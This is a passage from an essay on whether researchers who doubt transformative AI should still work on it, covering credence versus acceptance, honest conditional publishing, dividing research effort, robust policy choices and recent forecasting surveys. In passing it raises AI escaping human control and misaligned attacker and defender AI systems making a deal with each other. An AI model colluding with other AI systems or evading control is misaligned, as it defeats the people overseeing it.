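Two doubters with the same credence could therefore hold different views in Barnett's sense. One might find the arguments that transformative AI will come convincing, but give it a 10% chance because so many experts she respects reject them. The other might find the arguments weak, and give it as much as 10% only because colleagues he respects find them strong. Barnett's account allows the first to defend the view that transformative AI will come as her own in a seminar, and encourages the second to argue against it.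 Both can still write the same emergency plans, and both should use 10% when deciding whether the plans are worth writing.

This does not allow people to ignore evidence of their own biases. Barnett gives the example of an admissions committee member who learns that she tends to overrate male applicants and should correct for it. Likewise, researchers who know they are easily carried away by dramatic stories about the future should correct for that before deciding which arguments seem right.

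### Pascal's wager

The conditional bet can look like Pascal's wager, the 17th-century argument from which Pascal's mugging takes its name. Blaise Pascal argued that a believer gains infinite happiness if God exists and loses little if not, so belief is the better bet even if God's existence is improbable. Pascal knew that people can't simply decide to believe. He advised unbelievers to act as believers do, by taking holy water and having masses said, until belief followed.

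Pascal's wager and the conditional bet both combine a small probability with a large payoff, but Pascal's payoff goes to people who believe. A safety test for AI systems works just as well if its author thought nobody would ever need it. The doubter therefore gains nothing by raising their credence, and would make worse choices if they did. Someone who persuaded themselves to go from 10% to 50% would start accepting projects that are worth doing only if the probability is at least 30%, which they ought to refuse.

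Fleisher discusses an example from Roderick Firth in which an atheist scientist can get a grant from a religious organisation only by sincerely believing in God, because the scientist is too bad a liar to pretend. The grant would fund research that would teach the scientist many truths. Fleisher thinks it would still be irrational to believe in God for that reason, but suggests that the scientist might rationally endorse theism instead. Endorsement wouldn't get the scientist the grant, since only genuine belief will convince the organisation.

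Doubters can keep their low credence in transformative AI at an AI organisation that asks only for good work. If the organisation hired only people with a high credence, it would be paying for belief as well as work, which would put doubters in the atheist's position.

Pascal's advice about holy water raises a problem for the doubter. Someone who spends every working day reasoning as if transformative AI were coming may begin to expect it without learning anything new. Psychologists have studied whether arguing a side changes what people believe. To guard against this, a doubter can write down their credence and their reasons before starting, and later check whether evidence explains any change.

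### Honesty

Readers of a long paper on how to govern transformative AI will probably assume that its author expects such AI to arrive. An author who puts the chance at 10% may therefore mislead them without writing anything false.

Philosophers have argued about a similar question, whether researchers may publish claims they don't believe. Plakias argues in *Publishing without belief* (2019) that there is nothing wrong with it. *Scientific conclusions need not be accurate, justified, or believed by their authors* (Dang and Bright 2021) goes further, and uses William H. Bragg's early 20th-century physics as an example of successful science that broke the usual rules for assertion. In *Against Publishing Without Belief*, Basu compares the practice to the spread of misinformation and blames the pressure to publish for both.

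The answer depends partly on what readers will do with the claim. In *Endorsement and Assertion*, Fleisher distinguishes assertions that add evidence from assertions that advocate a theory. If a biologist reports the result of a DNA test, colleagues will rely on it, so she needs strong grounds. If she then asserts that people domesticated dogs twice, colleagues who favour a single domestication will argue with her, and the argument is useful even if she isn't sure. Fleisher's real-life example is Greger Larson, an evolutionary biologist at Oxford who championed the theory of two domestications. When a journalist asked how confident he was, Larson said, "If I was being bold, I'd say it's a 7 out of 10."

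Larson still thought his theory more likely true than false. Someone who gives transformative AI a 10% chance but writes that it is coming would be much further from their own opinion, and readers outside the field might not know that they were supposed to argue with the claim. The doubter can avoid this problem by writing conditional statements, such as "If AI takes over the research at a leading company, outside inspectors will have only weeks to react." They can fully believe this while doubting that AI will take over the research.

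They still have to justify the claim about inspectors. Adding "if" doesn't make it acceptable to guess the number of weeks, because colleagues may use that number in their own plans and so, in Fleisher's terms, treat it as evidence.

The doubter should also say how likely they think transformative AI is, since readers tend to infer this from the choice of topic. A sentence such as "The author thinks there is about a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2050" corrects that inference. Without such sentences, readers who want to know whether experts expect transformative AI could mistake doubters' conditional papers for predictions that it will come.

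Stating a probability isn't always enough. In *Problems with Publishing Philosophical Claims We Don't Believe*, Sarıhan (2022) argues that authors must not hide substantive reasons for doubting what they defend. In one example, a philosopher who opposes torture finds a flaw in a popular objection to it. She leaves out the better objections to make her article easier to publish, and calls it "A Defence of Interrogation by Torture". Her arguments may be sound, but she has withheld evidence that readers need.

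Doubters should explain their doubts in a paper when their reasons bear on its claims. Someone who doubts transformative AI because they expect a shortage of electricity can write about how courts should treat AI agents without discussing power stations. Someone who doubts it because they think AI agents will always be unreliable should say so in that paper, and not just report a 10% credence, since courts would have to deal with unreliable agents very differently.

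Conditional statements are less useful in advocacy. "If transformative AI comes, this law will prevent a disaster" does not by itself justify passing the law, because legislators also need to know how likely transformative AI is and how much of a burden the law would be without it. A doubter who tells them only the conditional leaves out a fact that might change their vote. It would be honest to say, "I think this danger is unlikely, but the law's burden is small enough to make it worth passing anyway." A campaign manager might reasonably fear that this would lose votes, so an honest advocate may be pressed to hide the doubt. A researcher can more easily avoid that pressure.

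Barnett's public-policy example leads to a similar conclusion. Gavin, an expert, thinks a policy would do good, but most other experts expect it to do harm, and he has usually been wrong in past disputes of this kind. He should veto the policy if he is governor, but argue for it if he is on a committee of experts, because the others can find his mistakes. A doubter who is a minister's only adviser is in a position closer to the governor's, and should give their overall judgement instead of arguing one side.

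In *A Defense of Endorsement*, Fleisher accepts that assertions meant for fellow researchers may reach people who take them as testimony. He thinks the benefits of debate outweigh the occasional confusion, and wants philosophers to make the difference between research debate and testimony more widely known. That seems reasonable for a philosophy journal. But many papers on AI strategy are written for officials and journalists, who may repeat the conclusion without the condition that transformative AI comes. A doubter should at least put that condition in the title or first paragraph, and should not sign a joint statement that transformative AI is likely.

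### Dividing the work

So far, the doubter has had to justify working on something unlikely, but a group of researchers can make a mistake if none of them works on it. Kitcher tells a story about chemists who want to know the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray photographs or guess at the structure by building models. Everyone agrees that X-rays give an individual the better chance, so every chemist uses them, and they still haven't found the structure.

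An example with invented numbers shows how much the chemists might lose. Suppose approach I is right with probability 0.6, approach II is right with probability 0.3, and neither is right with probability 0.1. If *n* people work on the right approach, they succeed with probability *n*/(*n* + 1), so one person has a 1 in 2 chance and two have a 2 in 3 chance. Nobody can succeed with a wrong approach. Ten researchers then have the following chances of success.

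| Working on I | Working on II | Chance that the group succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 54.5% |
| 9 | 1 | 69.0% |
| 8 | 2 | 73.3% |
| 7 | 3 | 75.0% |
| 6 | 4 | 75.4% |
| 5 | 5 | 75.0% |
| 0 | 10 | 27.3% |

The best split puts six researchers on approach I and four on approach II, although all ten agree that approach I is twice as likely to be right. The first person to switch makes the largest difference. Approach I loses about half a percentage point when its tenth worker leaves, while approach II gains 15 points. It hardly matters whether three, four or five people work on approach II.

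This depends on how quickly extra workers stop being useful. Kitcher's first formula for an approach's chance of success is *p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)), where *p* is the chance it would have with unlimited workers and *k* measures how quickly it responds to effort. With *N* researchers in total, the best number to put on approach I is

(*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂) / 2*k*.

If *k* is 0.3, the formula gives 6.2 of the ten researchers for approach I, close to the figure in the table. If *k* is 0.05, it gives 11.9. All ten should then work on approach I, the better one, because they are too few to exhaust it.

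Kitcher also considers approaches that need a critical mass of researchers. One person who switches to such an approach achieves very little alone, so nobody wants to go first, even if the group would do better with several people working on it. He suggests that a laboratory director who can move a whole team might solve this problem. A doubter at an AI organisation could face the same problem if their project needs three colleagues and nobody will join.

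### Credit for being first

The researchers can split up without being ordered to. Kitcher imagines chemists who care only about winning a prize, and assumes that everyone using the successful approach has an equal chance of getting it. In the example above, if all ten work on approach I, each has a 5.5% chance of the prize. The first to switch to approach II would have a 15% chance. People keep switching until seven are on approach I and three on approach II, when nobody can gain by moving. The group's chance of success is then 75%, close to the best possible.

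Strevens, in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), uses this kind of reasoning to explain why scientists give the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first and almost none to those close behind. A second discovery of the same thing adds little for society, so the rule rewards researchers for working where they can make a first discovery more likely. Strevens also considers rewarding each researcher according to how much they raise their project's chance of success. In the example, this produces the six–four split exactly. The sixth person on approach I adds 1.4 percentage points but would add only 1.0 as the fifth person on approach II, and people on approach II would also add less by moving.

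Fleisher thinks researchers don't need the prize, because they can care directly about adding as much as possible to the group's chance of success. Kitcher had considered a similar answer and called it "redefinition", because it removes the conflict between individual and group by changing what counts as individually rational. Both can be right here, since a selfish researcher has no reason to follow Fleisher's rule, but a doubter who took up AI work to do good already cares about the difference their work makes.

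Credit is a weaker guide in AI strategy than in chemistry. Nobody will discover whose plans would have worked if transformative AI never comes, and even if it comes and the outcome is good, people may not be able to tell which plan helped. In the meantime researchers get credit for impressing colleagues, who may prefer work on the future they expect. That would draw people towards the popular approach, the opposite of what happens in Strevens's account.

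### Keeping a rejected idea alive

Researchers can also agree too soon because they learn from each other too quickly. Kevin Zollman studied this in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), using research on stomach ulcers as an example. In 1954 a study of more than a thousand patients found no bacteria living in their stomachs, and most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived the idea in the 1980s, and it turned out to be correct.

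In Zollman's computer simulations, imaginary scientists choose between two methods, one of which is slightly better. Each scientist tries whichever method they currently think is better and shares the results with the scientists they are connected to. If the better method happens to give poor results early on and everyone hears about them, they may all drop it, and then nobody collects the results that would have corrected the mistake.

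Groups with fewer connections were slower to settle on a method but more often chose the better one, because unlucky results in one part of the group took longer to discourage the rest. Groups whose members began with strong opinions did well for a similar reason, since stubborn scientists kept testing a method that others had rejected. But groups with both few connections and strong opinions did badly, because diversity had to be temporary to help and their disagreement lasted too long.

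Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor's *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) tested how widely the benefit of fewer connections holds by varying the number of scientists, the size of each experiment and the difference in quality between the two methods. Fewer connections helped only in a narrow range of cases where learning was hard because there were few scientists, the experiments were small and the two methods were almost equally good. In easier cases, well-connected groups were just as likely to find the better method and found it sooner.

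AI strategy may not be in that narrow range, even though the field is small and its evidence is poor. Scientists in the simulations get a new result every time they try a method, but nobody can run a hundred transitions to transformative AI and count how many went well. Keeping researchers apart preserves different opinions, but it can't produce the results that eventually settle the matter in the simulations. It also takes time, which could be scarce if transformative AI comes early.

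### From chemistry to AI strategy

Kitcher assumes that the chemists will recognise a correct answer when they find one, and that work on the wrong approach wastes effort but does no other harm. Neither assumption is safe for AI strategy. A policy designed for a future that doesn't happen may do damage, and two groups preparing for different futures can undo each other's work.

The chemists also value success equally whichever approach is right, whereas preparing for one future may be worth much more than preparing for another. If success with approach II in the earlier example were worth ten times as much as success with approach I, the best split would be three people on approach I and seven on approach II. So a group might put most of its people on a hypothesis it thinks only 30% likely.

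The conclusion also depends on who is in the group. If the ten researchers represent everyone who studies society's future, most of them already work on the assumption that AI will not transform it. Kitcher's reasoning then supports having a few people work on transformative AI, including some who doubt that it will come. If the ten are the staff of one AI organisation, approach I might be preparing for early arrival and approach II preparing for late arrival. The same reasoning would then support having some of the staff prepare for the less likely date.

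Kitcher's model is about what people work on, not what they believe. Someone who expects transformative AI early can study what happens if it arrives late, and someone who doubts it will come can still work on it. An organisation that wants four of its ten researchers on the less likely approach could assign them to it. It has a reason to look for people who disagree only if they do that work better than assigned researchers or notice things that the others miss.

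## Policy analysis: projects that help or harm if AI is not transformative

If transformative AI never comes, a paper about it wastes only the time spent on it, but a law meant to control it still binds people. How much harm the law does depends on what AI turns out to be instead.

### Defences that work against each other

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that a defence against one future can make another more dangerous. They compared a future with normal AI to one with uncontrollable superintelligence, which is a higher bar than transformative AI.

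A government might allow only a few licensed companies to build the most powerful systems. If the danger is an AI that escapes human control, this might help, because officials can watch five companies more easily than five hundred. If AI is a normal technology, the main danger comes from people who use it to attack, exploit or dominate others, and the rule gives a few companies more power over everyone else. Thousands of products would also depend on the same few models, so one flaw could expose all of them, much as worms in the 2000s spread through the many computers running Microsoft Windows. Outside researchers would lose the access they need to study the risks.

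Open models, which anyone can download and modify, have the opposite effects. They spread power and let more people build defences, but nobody could withdraw one that turned out to be uncontrollable. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a compromise would solve this. For example, a moderately strict licensing rule might protect the big companies from competition without containing dangerous models.

The AI Futures Project replied that few people in AI safety, if any, want to ban open models and leave companies alone. It expects companies' own models to become dangerous long before open ones do, so it would restrict the companies first or slow development by international treaty. It thinks these measures would reduce the concentration of power and the risk of losing control, and would also help open developers catch up.

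This answers part of the argument well, since a limit on the largest developers does not protect them from competitors as a licence might. Such a limit would still do harm if AI is normal, because it would delay useful products, and a treaty would need inspectors with power over data centres. The amount of harm depends on the details, and a doubter who helps to draft the rule could reduce it by exempting small developers or by making the rule expire unless the legislature renews it.

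### Measures meant for any future

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, meaning a society's capacity to limit harm and recover from it. They sort resilience measures into four groups:

- **Society in general:** protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets.
- **Capacity to respond:** research on AI risks, transparency rules for developers, technical experts in government, international cooperation and public understanding of AI.
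- **Defences and safeguards:** early warning systems, defences against known risks, help for defenders who want to use AI, incident reporting, and legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers.
- **Spreading AI and control over it:** competition, open models, wide access to AI for defence, and several regulators instead of one.

They call everything in the first three groups "no regret" policies, which would help whatever AI turns out to be. They accept that spreading AI could make a superintelligence harder to control, but they still recommend spreading AI cautiously while governments get better at changing course.

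"No regret" means only that a policy is better than nothing. The same money and staff might have done more good elsewhere. In the break-even formula, *b* is above zero, but *d*, the value of the best alternative in an ordinary future, may be higher.

These measures may also achieve little in the most extreme futures. The AI Futures Project compares ordinary security measures to a good password, which keeps out most criminals but not Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service. If AI systems become much more capable than people, it thinks the only adequate defence is to make sure those systems don't want to harm anyone. Even helping defenders adopt AI could backfire, because the attackers' and defenders' systems might make a deal with each other if both were misaligned.

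That objection applies mainly to superintelligence. If transformative AI remained weak enough for people to control, resilience would be very valuable. But someone who doubts that transformative AI will come, and thinks it would soon lead to superintelligence if it did, should value these projects less in the scenario where it comes.

The AI Futures Project also questions whether spreading AI would help governments respond to a shock. It asks whether a government could more easily tighten sanctions on a terrorist group at short notice with a few large banks or with thousands of cryptocurrencies. Resilience can mean surviving the failure of any one part, which a system with many parts does, or responding quickly to a shock, which is harder when nobody can change all the parts at once.

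### The cost of extraordinary intervention

Kapoor and Narayanan returned to restrictions in a May 2026 essay, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who agreed with them that AI was changing the job market slowly but thought that its cyber and biological risks justified extraordinary regulation. They describe an intervention as more extraordinary the more of these features it has:

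- It restricts people because of harms that someone predicts, not harms that have happened.
- It burdens people who don't directly cause the harm, such as companies whose tools criminals misuse.
- It bypasses normal lawmaking, for instance through an emergency declaration.

An intervention with more of these features needs a stronger justification. They regard export controls on chips as modest and place voluntary pre-release testing fairly low on the scale. Requiring government approval for every new model would rank much higher.

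Their main worry is that modest restrictions would grow into severe ones. Controlling nuclear weapons has taken a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and military confrontation, and it was feasible only because enriched uranium is hard to get. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and rivals can match the leading models within months. A government determined to keep a capability out of the wrong hands would therefore have to restrict open models, then paid access to closed ones, and perhaps where researchers may work.

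Their best historical example is encryption. The American government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed back doors into private communications, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. If the restrictions had lasted, the damage could have far exceeded the money spent campaigning for them.

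This supports a negative *b* for some restrictions, but it is one case that opponents of restriction chose. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves mention that people accepted more government surveillance after terrorists began to use dynamite. The encryption case is also no evidence about the benefits of restricting a technology that might threaten civilisation. A doubter can take some comfort from it, because it shows that governments can reverse a mistaken restriction, though this may take years.

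Resilience has a mixed record too. For years, automated tools that anyone could download have found software flaws on a scale no person could match. Defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did because they had fuller access to the systems being tested. But according to the essay, attackers had the upper hand for a time in the early internet, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. The essay also predicts that AI will put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. In biosecurity, an attacker with good instructions still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous substances.

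A restriction can also be part of a plan for resilience. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic held back a model with unusual hacking ability but let selected organisations use it to secure their software. Kapoor and Narayanan call such efforts important but insufficient, and grant that limiting access may help in the short run. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), which drew on workshops with more than 300 people, recommends delaying broad access to capabilities that favour attackers while strengthening defence. A delay of a few months, with a list of repairs to make during it, would do little harm if the danger proved exaggerated.

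Kapoor and Narayanan suspect that governments have neglected resilience because it requires new laws, funding and cooperation between many agencies, while a president can act alone against a few companies. In November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues still called it the most neglected defence. Neglect usually makes one more person's work more valuable, but if resilience is neglected because the work is hard to get done, a doubter should not assume that a sensible proposal will become a working programme.

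### What both camps accept

The AI Futures Project describes Narayanan and Kapoor as "maybe 75% allies and only 25% opponents". In a joint statement that Asterisk published in November 2025, both sides agree that nobody has solved alignment and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They would not let current systems control nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions. They want companies to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test models during and after training, and governments to employ people who understand the technology. They also agree that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, and that a rapid, secret gain in capabilities would be dangerous.

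None of the statement's eleven points endorses licences, a slowdown or limits on open models. The two camps therefore agree mostly on measures that have few downsides if AI is normal, and leave out those that could do serious harm in one of the futures. Their list is a good place for a doubter to look for projects, but it is less useful as evidence that the measures would be enough if transformative AI came. The AI 2027 team expects forms of control other than alignment to fail as AI becomes superhuman.

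Agreement hasn't led to much action either. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan were still waiting for concrete federal measures on transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers, all of which both camps supported. Helping to pass one of these measures could do more good than finding another point of agreement.

The Federation of American Scientists also considers people who think that AI is a "mirage", an overhyped technology whose limits will persist. It finds that they, too, could support better measurement, more transparency and more expertise in government. Their reasons would differ, since a good test exposes both products that don't work and products that are dangerous.

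*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that their policies may be right because AI is abnormal, since the West must not slow its defences while its adversaries get better at attacking. When people with opposed forecasts support the same policy, that is some evidence that the policy is robust, but they may mean different things by it. The reply also argues that the West should keep control over the direction of AI, which is hard to combine with releasing open models to everyone.

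### Sorting the work

If transformative AI doesn't come, AI may still be powerful or it may disappoint, and a project can do well in one case and badly in the other. The table gives rough judgements based on the arguments above.

| Kind of work | AI is transformative | AI is powerful but normal | AI disappoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual research | Possibly very valuable | Little value | Almost none |
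| Forecasting | Valuable if early enough | Valuable | Valuable |
| Monitoring and incident reporting | Valuable | Valuable | Some value |
| Biosecurity and cyber defence | Valuable, but less so against superintelligence | Valuable | Valuable |
| Licensing and restrictions | Possibly very valuable | Often harmful | Harmful |
| Advocacy | Depends on the policy | Depends on the policy | Likely to cost credibility |

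Conceptual research, such as working out how countries should share power after an intelligence explosion, is the closest to a pure bet on AI being transformative. It does little harm if readers know it is conditional. The main danger, as people in the mirage camp fear, is that it could distract officials from fraud, bad procurement and systems that don't work.

Forecasting is useful in every column because what people should do depends on whether AI will be transformative. A forecaster who correctly shows that transformation is not close can save a country from a needless law. Both sides of the joint statement want measures that would distinguish their two futures before either arrives. Kapoor and colleagues are starting a nonprofit research group whose work will include looking for such evidence. But the evidence may come too late. The Federation of American Scientists advises officials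 to ask whether evidence is likely to arrive before the risks or benefits are locked in, and whether anyone can speed up its arrival.

Monitoring could fill a gap in what is known about AI's harms. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the AI Incident Database relies on news reports, so it reflects what journalists choose to cover, and little is known about how criminals actually use AI. They want more funding for research on questions like these, which matter most if AI is a normal technology. The AI Futures Project objects that papers on concerns such as bias and fairness already outnumber papers on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one at major AI conferences. Both points can be true, because research on bias may not cover how criminals use AI.

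Biosecurity and cyber defence also protect against attackers who don't use AI, so they keep their value if AI is not transformative. The Federation of American Scientists warns against using resilience as an excuse to ignore dangers that are preventable at the source. This warning matters less for someone who doubts that transformative AI will come than for a government, because one person can specialise but a government has to cover everything.

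The value of advocacy comes mostly from the policy it promotes, but advocacy also changes who is on which side. Narayanan and Kapoor report that the 2024 fight over California's AI safety bill united companies protecting their interests with scholars and advocates for progress. The latter thought the government was overstepping its authority, because its reasons for the bill would convince only people who already shared the bill's assumptions. Narayanan and Kapoor are not neutral, but the mechanism is plausible. A campaign that unites its opponents makes later laws harder to pass, so it can lower *a* as well as *b*.

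### Three projects compared

Suppose a doubter can choose between conceptual research (A), an incident-reporting system (B) and a campaign for strict licensing (C). The values are invented.

| Project | Value if transformative | Value if not | Expected value at 5% | At 20% | At 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 5 | **20** | 60 |
| B | 30 | 15 | **15.75** | 18 | 24 |
| C | 120 | −20 | −13 | 8 | **64** |

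With these figures, B is the best choice for anyone who puts the probability of transformative AI below about 18%, A is best from there up to 50%, and C is best above 50%. C is therefore never the best choice for someone who thinks transformative AI is unlikely, even though it does the most good if transformative AI comes.

At a 10% credence in transformative AI, B has an expected value of 16.5 units. To match it, A would have to be worth 165 units if transformative AI came, and C 345. A doubter should therefore usually favour robust projects, and require a much larger potential benefit from a project that could do harm than from one that would merely be useless.

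Sometimes the harm can be reduced instead. If the licensing law expired when the danger failed to appear, its harm might fall from 20 units to 2. If it still did as much good when needed, C would become the best of the three for anyone with a credence above about 16%. A doubter with legal skills might do more good by improving a risky proposal than by avoiding it.

### Suspicious convergence

Readers should be wary of B's figures. In the earlier example, malaria research was worth 5 units if transformative AI came and 10 if it didn't. B is worth more in both cases, so choosing it over malaria research would not be a bet, which is a convenient conclusion for an organisation that wants to recruit doubters.

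Lewis (2016), in *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence*, explains why such conclusions are usually wrong. He imagines an opera enthusiast, Oliver, who says that giving to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When his friend Eleanor replies that she cares about human welfare, Oliver says that the opera is best for that too. He could be right, but that would be a remarkable coincidence, and it is more likely that he believes this because he loves opera.

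The project that is best for a transformed world is unlikely to also be best for an ordinary one, even when the two goals go together. People who run fast also tend to throw far, but the best runner in the world is not the best thrower, partly because champions specialize in one event and neglect the other. Luck also matters, because many projects are nearly as good as the best one for a transformed world, and one of those will probably do better in an ordinary world. If the two rankings of 100 projects were unrelated, the top project in one would have a 1% chance of being top in the other. A positive relationship raises that chance, but usually not enough to make it likely.

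A robust project can be worth choosing even if it is best in neither future. Suppose the doubter lowers their estimate of B's value in an ordinary future from 15 units to 9. B is now worse than malaria research if transformative AI doesn't come, and worse than A if it does. Yet it is still the best choice for someone whose credence in transformative AI is between about 4% and 11%. If B's value in an ordinary future is only 6 units, it is never the best choice, which leaves the doubter to choose between malaria research and A.

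The case for robust projects depends on how much good they do in an ordinary future, and people at AI organisations have a motive to exaggerate it. Lewis suggests watching for plans that stay the same when the reasons for them change. Suppose a researcher started the incident-reporting system because they expected transformative AI, then lost confidence in that forecast, and now says the system is the best thing they could do for an ordinary world. They may be right, and Lewis stresses that bias doesn't make a claim false. But if they now care mainly about an ordinary world, they should compare the system with the best projects designed for that world, including ones unrelated to AI.

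## Forecasts and surveys: how likely transformative AI is thought to be

The break-even probabilities calculated earlier include 9.5% for a well-suited researcher and about 42% for the same researcher after correcting a rough estimate. The bet is worth making for a doubter who thinks transformative AI is more likely than their break-even probability. Many people have published estimates of how likely it is, but they were rarely answering the same question.

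### What people who expect a long wait now say

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers that a standing panel gave between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Its members include AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, who are people with outstanding forecasting records. The panel had 339 experts when Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues described it in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

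The Institute first asked panelists for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. It then asked them to assume that this happens and give the year. To count as AGI, a commercial system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of that occupation's useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as human labour.

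The median expert gave an 80% chance that this happens before 2100 and, if it does, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

It is easy to misread 2050 as the date by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. It leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. Multiplying through gives the experts about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the even-odds date is in the late 2050s. (This multiplies one median by another, so it is only approximate.)

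AGI in this sense might be neither necessary nor sufficient to transform the world. The same panel also answered a question closer to the definition used here, forecasting how AI will rank by 2040 on a ten-level scale of technologies, with electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. On average, experts gave AI a 35% chance of reaching level 9 or above, and superforecasters gave it 31.5%. Both groups considered level 8 the most likely single level, at about 35%, but AI could reach that level without being transformative.

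The same experts seem to see about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, but a 35% chance that AI will have an impact at least as large as agriculture's by 2040. Perhaps they think AI could have that impact without matching professionals at every kind of desk work. Some of the gap may also come from comparing a mean with a median, since a few very high answers raise a mean but not a median.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave newer figures in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel hosted in November 2026. Asked about extreme superintelligence within the next few years, Erdil put the chance of a software-only intelligence explosion in the next three years at 10–20%. Such an explosion might compress ten years of progress into six months on a fixed stock of chips. His median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI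 Futures Project, on the other side of the debate, put the chance of the explosion above 50%.

Erdil used to expect a longer wait. An earlier interview with Patel has a chapter called "AGI will take another 3 decades", and Ord's essay for Forethought cites Erdil's median of 2045 for the automation of remote work. Erdil's new date is five years earlier than that, for what sounds like a harder milestone.

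Ord's median date for AI that brings civilisational changes is 2038. His 80% interval is 3 to 100 years, which leaves a 10% chance that it comes sooner and a 10% chance that it comes later. In thinking about his book, he also used a 1 in 5 chance that it comes within five years.

These people doubt only that transformative AI will come within particular periods, and none of them thinks it will never come. For someone whose project would be out of date in three years, Ord counts as a doubter.

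### What the questions and samples leave out

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The results are now mainly of historical interest, but they show how much a question's wording can affect the answers. The researchers collectively gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave even odds by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the 69-year gap seems hard to justify.

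The 2047 figure was 13 years earlier than the result of a similar 2022 survey. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that such dates also depend on the analysts' choices. Each respondent gave only three pairs of years and probabilities, and the analysts had to choose how to draw a curve through each respondent's three points and how to combine the curves.

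Only about 15% of the people invited to the survey took part. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that researchers who don't worry about AI had been less likely to open it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, warns that surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve. Both effects would probably make the average forecast date too early. Grace and colleagues took steps to limit such bias and tested for it, but the views of the people who didn't respond remain unknown.

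The Institute's panel has a different problem, because its AGI question has panelists predict what other panelists will say. A panelist who expects AGI in 2040, but thinks experts will argue for ten years about whether it has arrived, should answer 2050. An earlier question asked what share of panelists would choose a given scenario, and readers complained that the report presented the answers as the scenario's probability. The Institute corrected the report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

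The panel also answered in May 2026, before that year's most surprising results in mathematics. Erdil's figures come from after them.

### How past forecasts did

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, and leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Todd is on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. The table adds two of the panel's own forecasts, one of them from the Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

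| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming test | Median expert: 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Median expert: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
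| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

The last forecast comes from the survey's successor, which AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* summarises as "sooner than we thought". In late 2024 this survey asked the researchers about problems such as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous mathematical questions, each with a million-dollar prize. OpenAI's agents solved one less than two years later. The Institute's panel had been closer, giving a 60% chance that AI would solve one or substantially help by 2040. Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

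People who expected very fast progress made smaller errors. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on measurable quantities had been about 65% as fast as in their scenario, and they later raised their estimate to about 75%. Todd estimates 70–90%.

This record is weaker evidence about transformative AI than it looks, because almost all of it concerns test scores and revenue over a year or two. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found no significant difference on 2025 forecasts between people who expected human-level AI by 2030 and people who expected it later. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the typical forecast for 2025 was about right on test scores, too low on revenue and too high on how much the public would care. People can therefore agree about next year's models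 and still disagree about their effect on the world.

Most forecasters, including Todd, also expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now. There have been none, and that part of the record supports the doubters.

### What is left to doubt

By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics. Doubters can therefore no longer say, as they reasonably could in 2024, that language models only recombine what people have already written and would never settle a deep open question. The remaining doubts are about AI's effect on the economy, its ability to do physical work, and whether it can speed up AI research.

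Patel's view on the third of these has changed a lot. According to Ord, Patel's median date for AI that learns any white-collar job as easily as a person does was 2032. By November 2026, when Patel published *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel expected superintelligence, a much more demanding milestone, by 2030.

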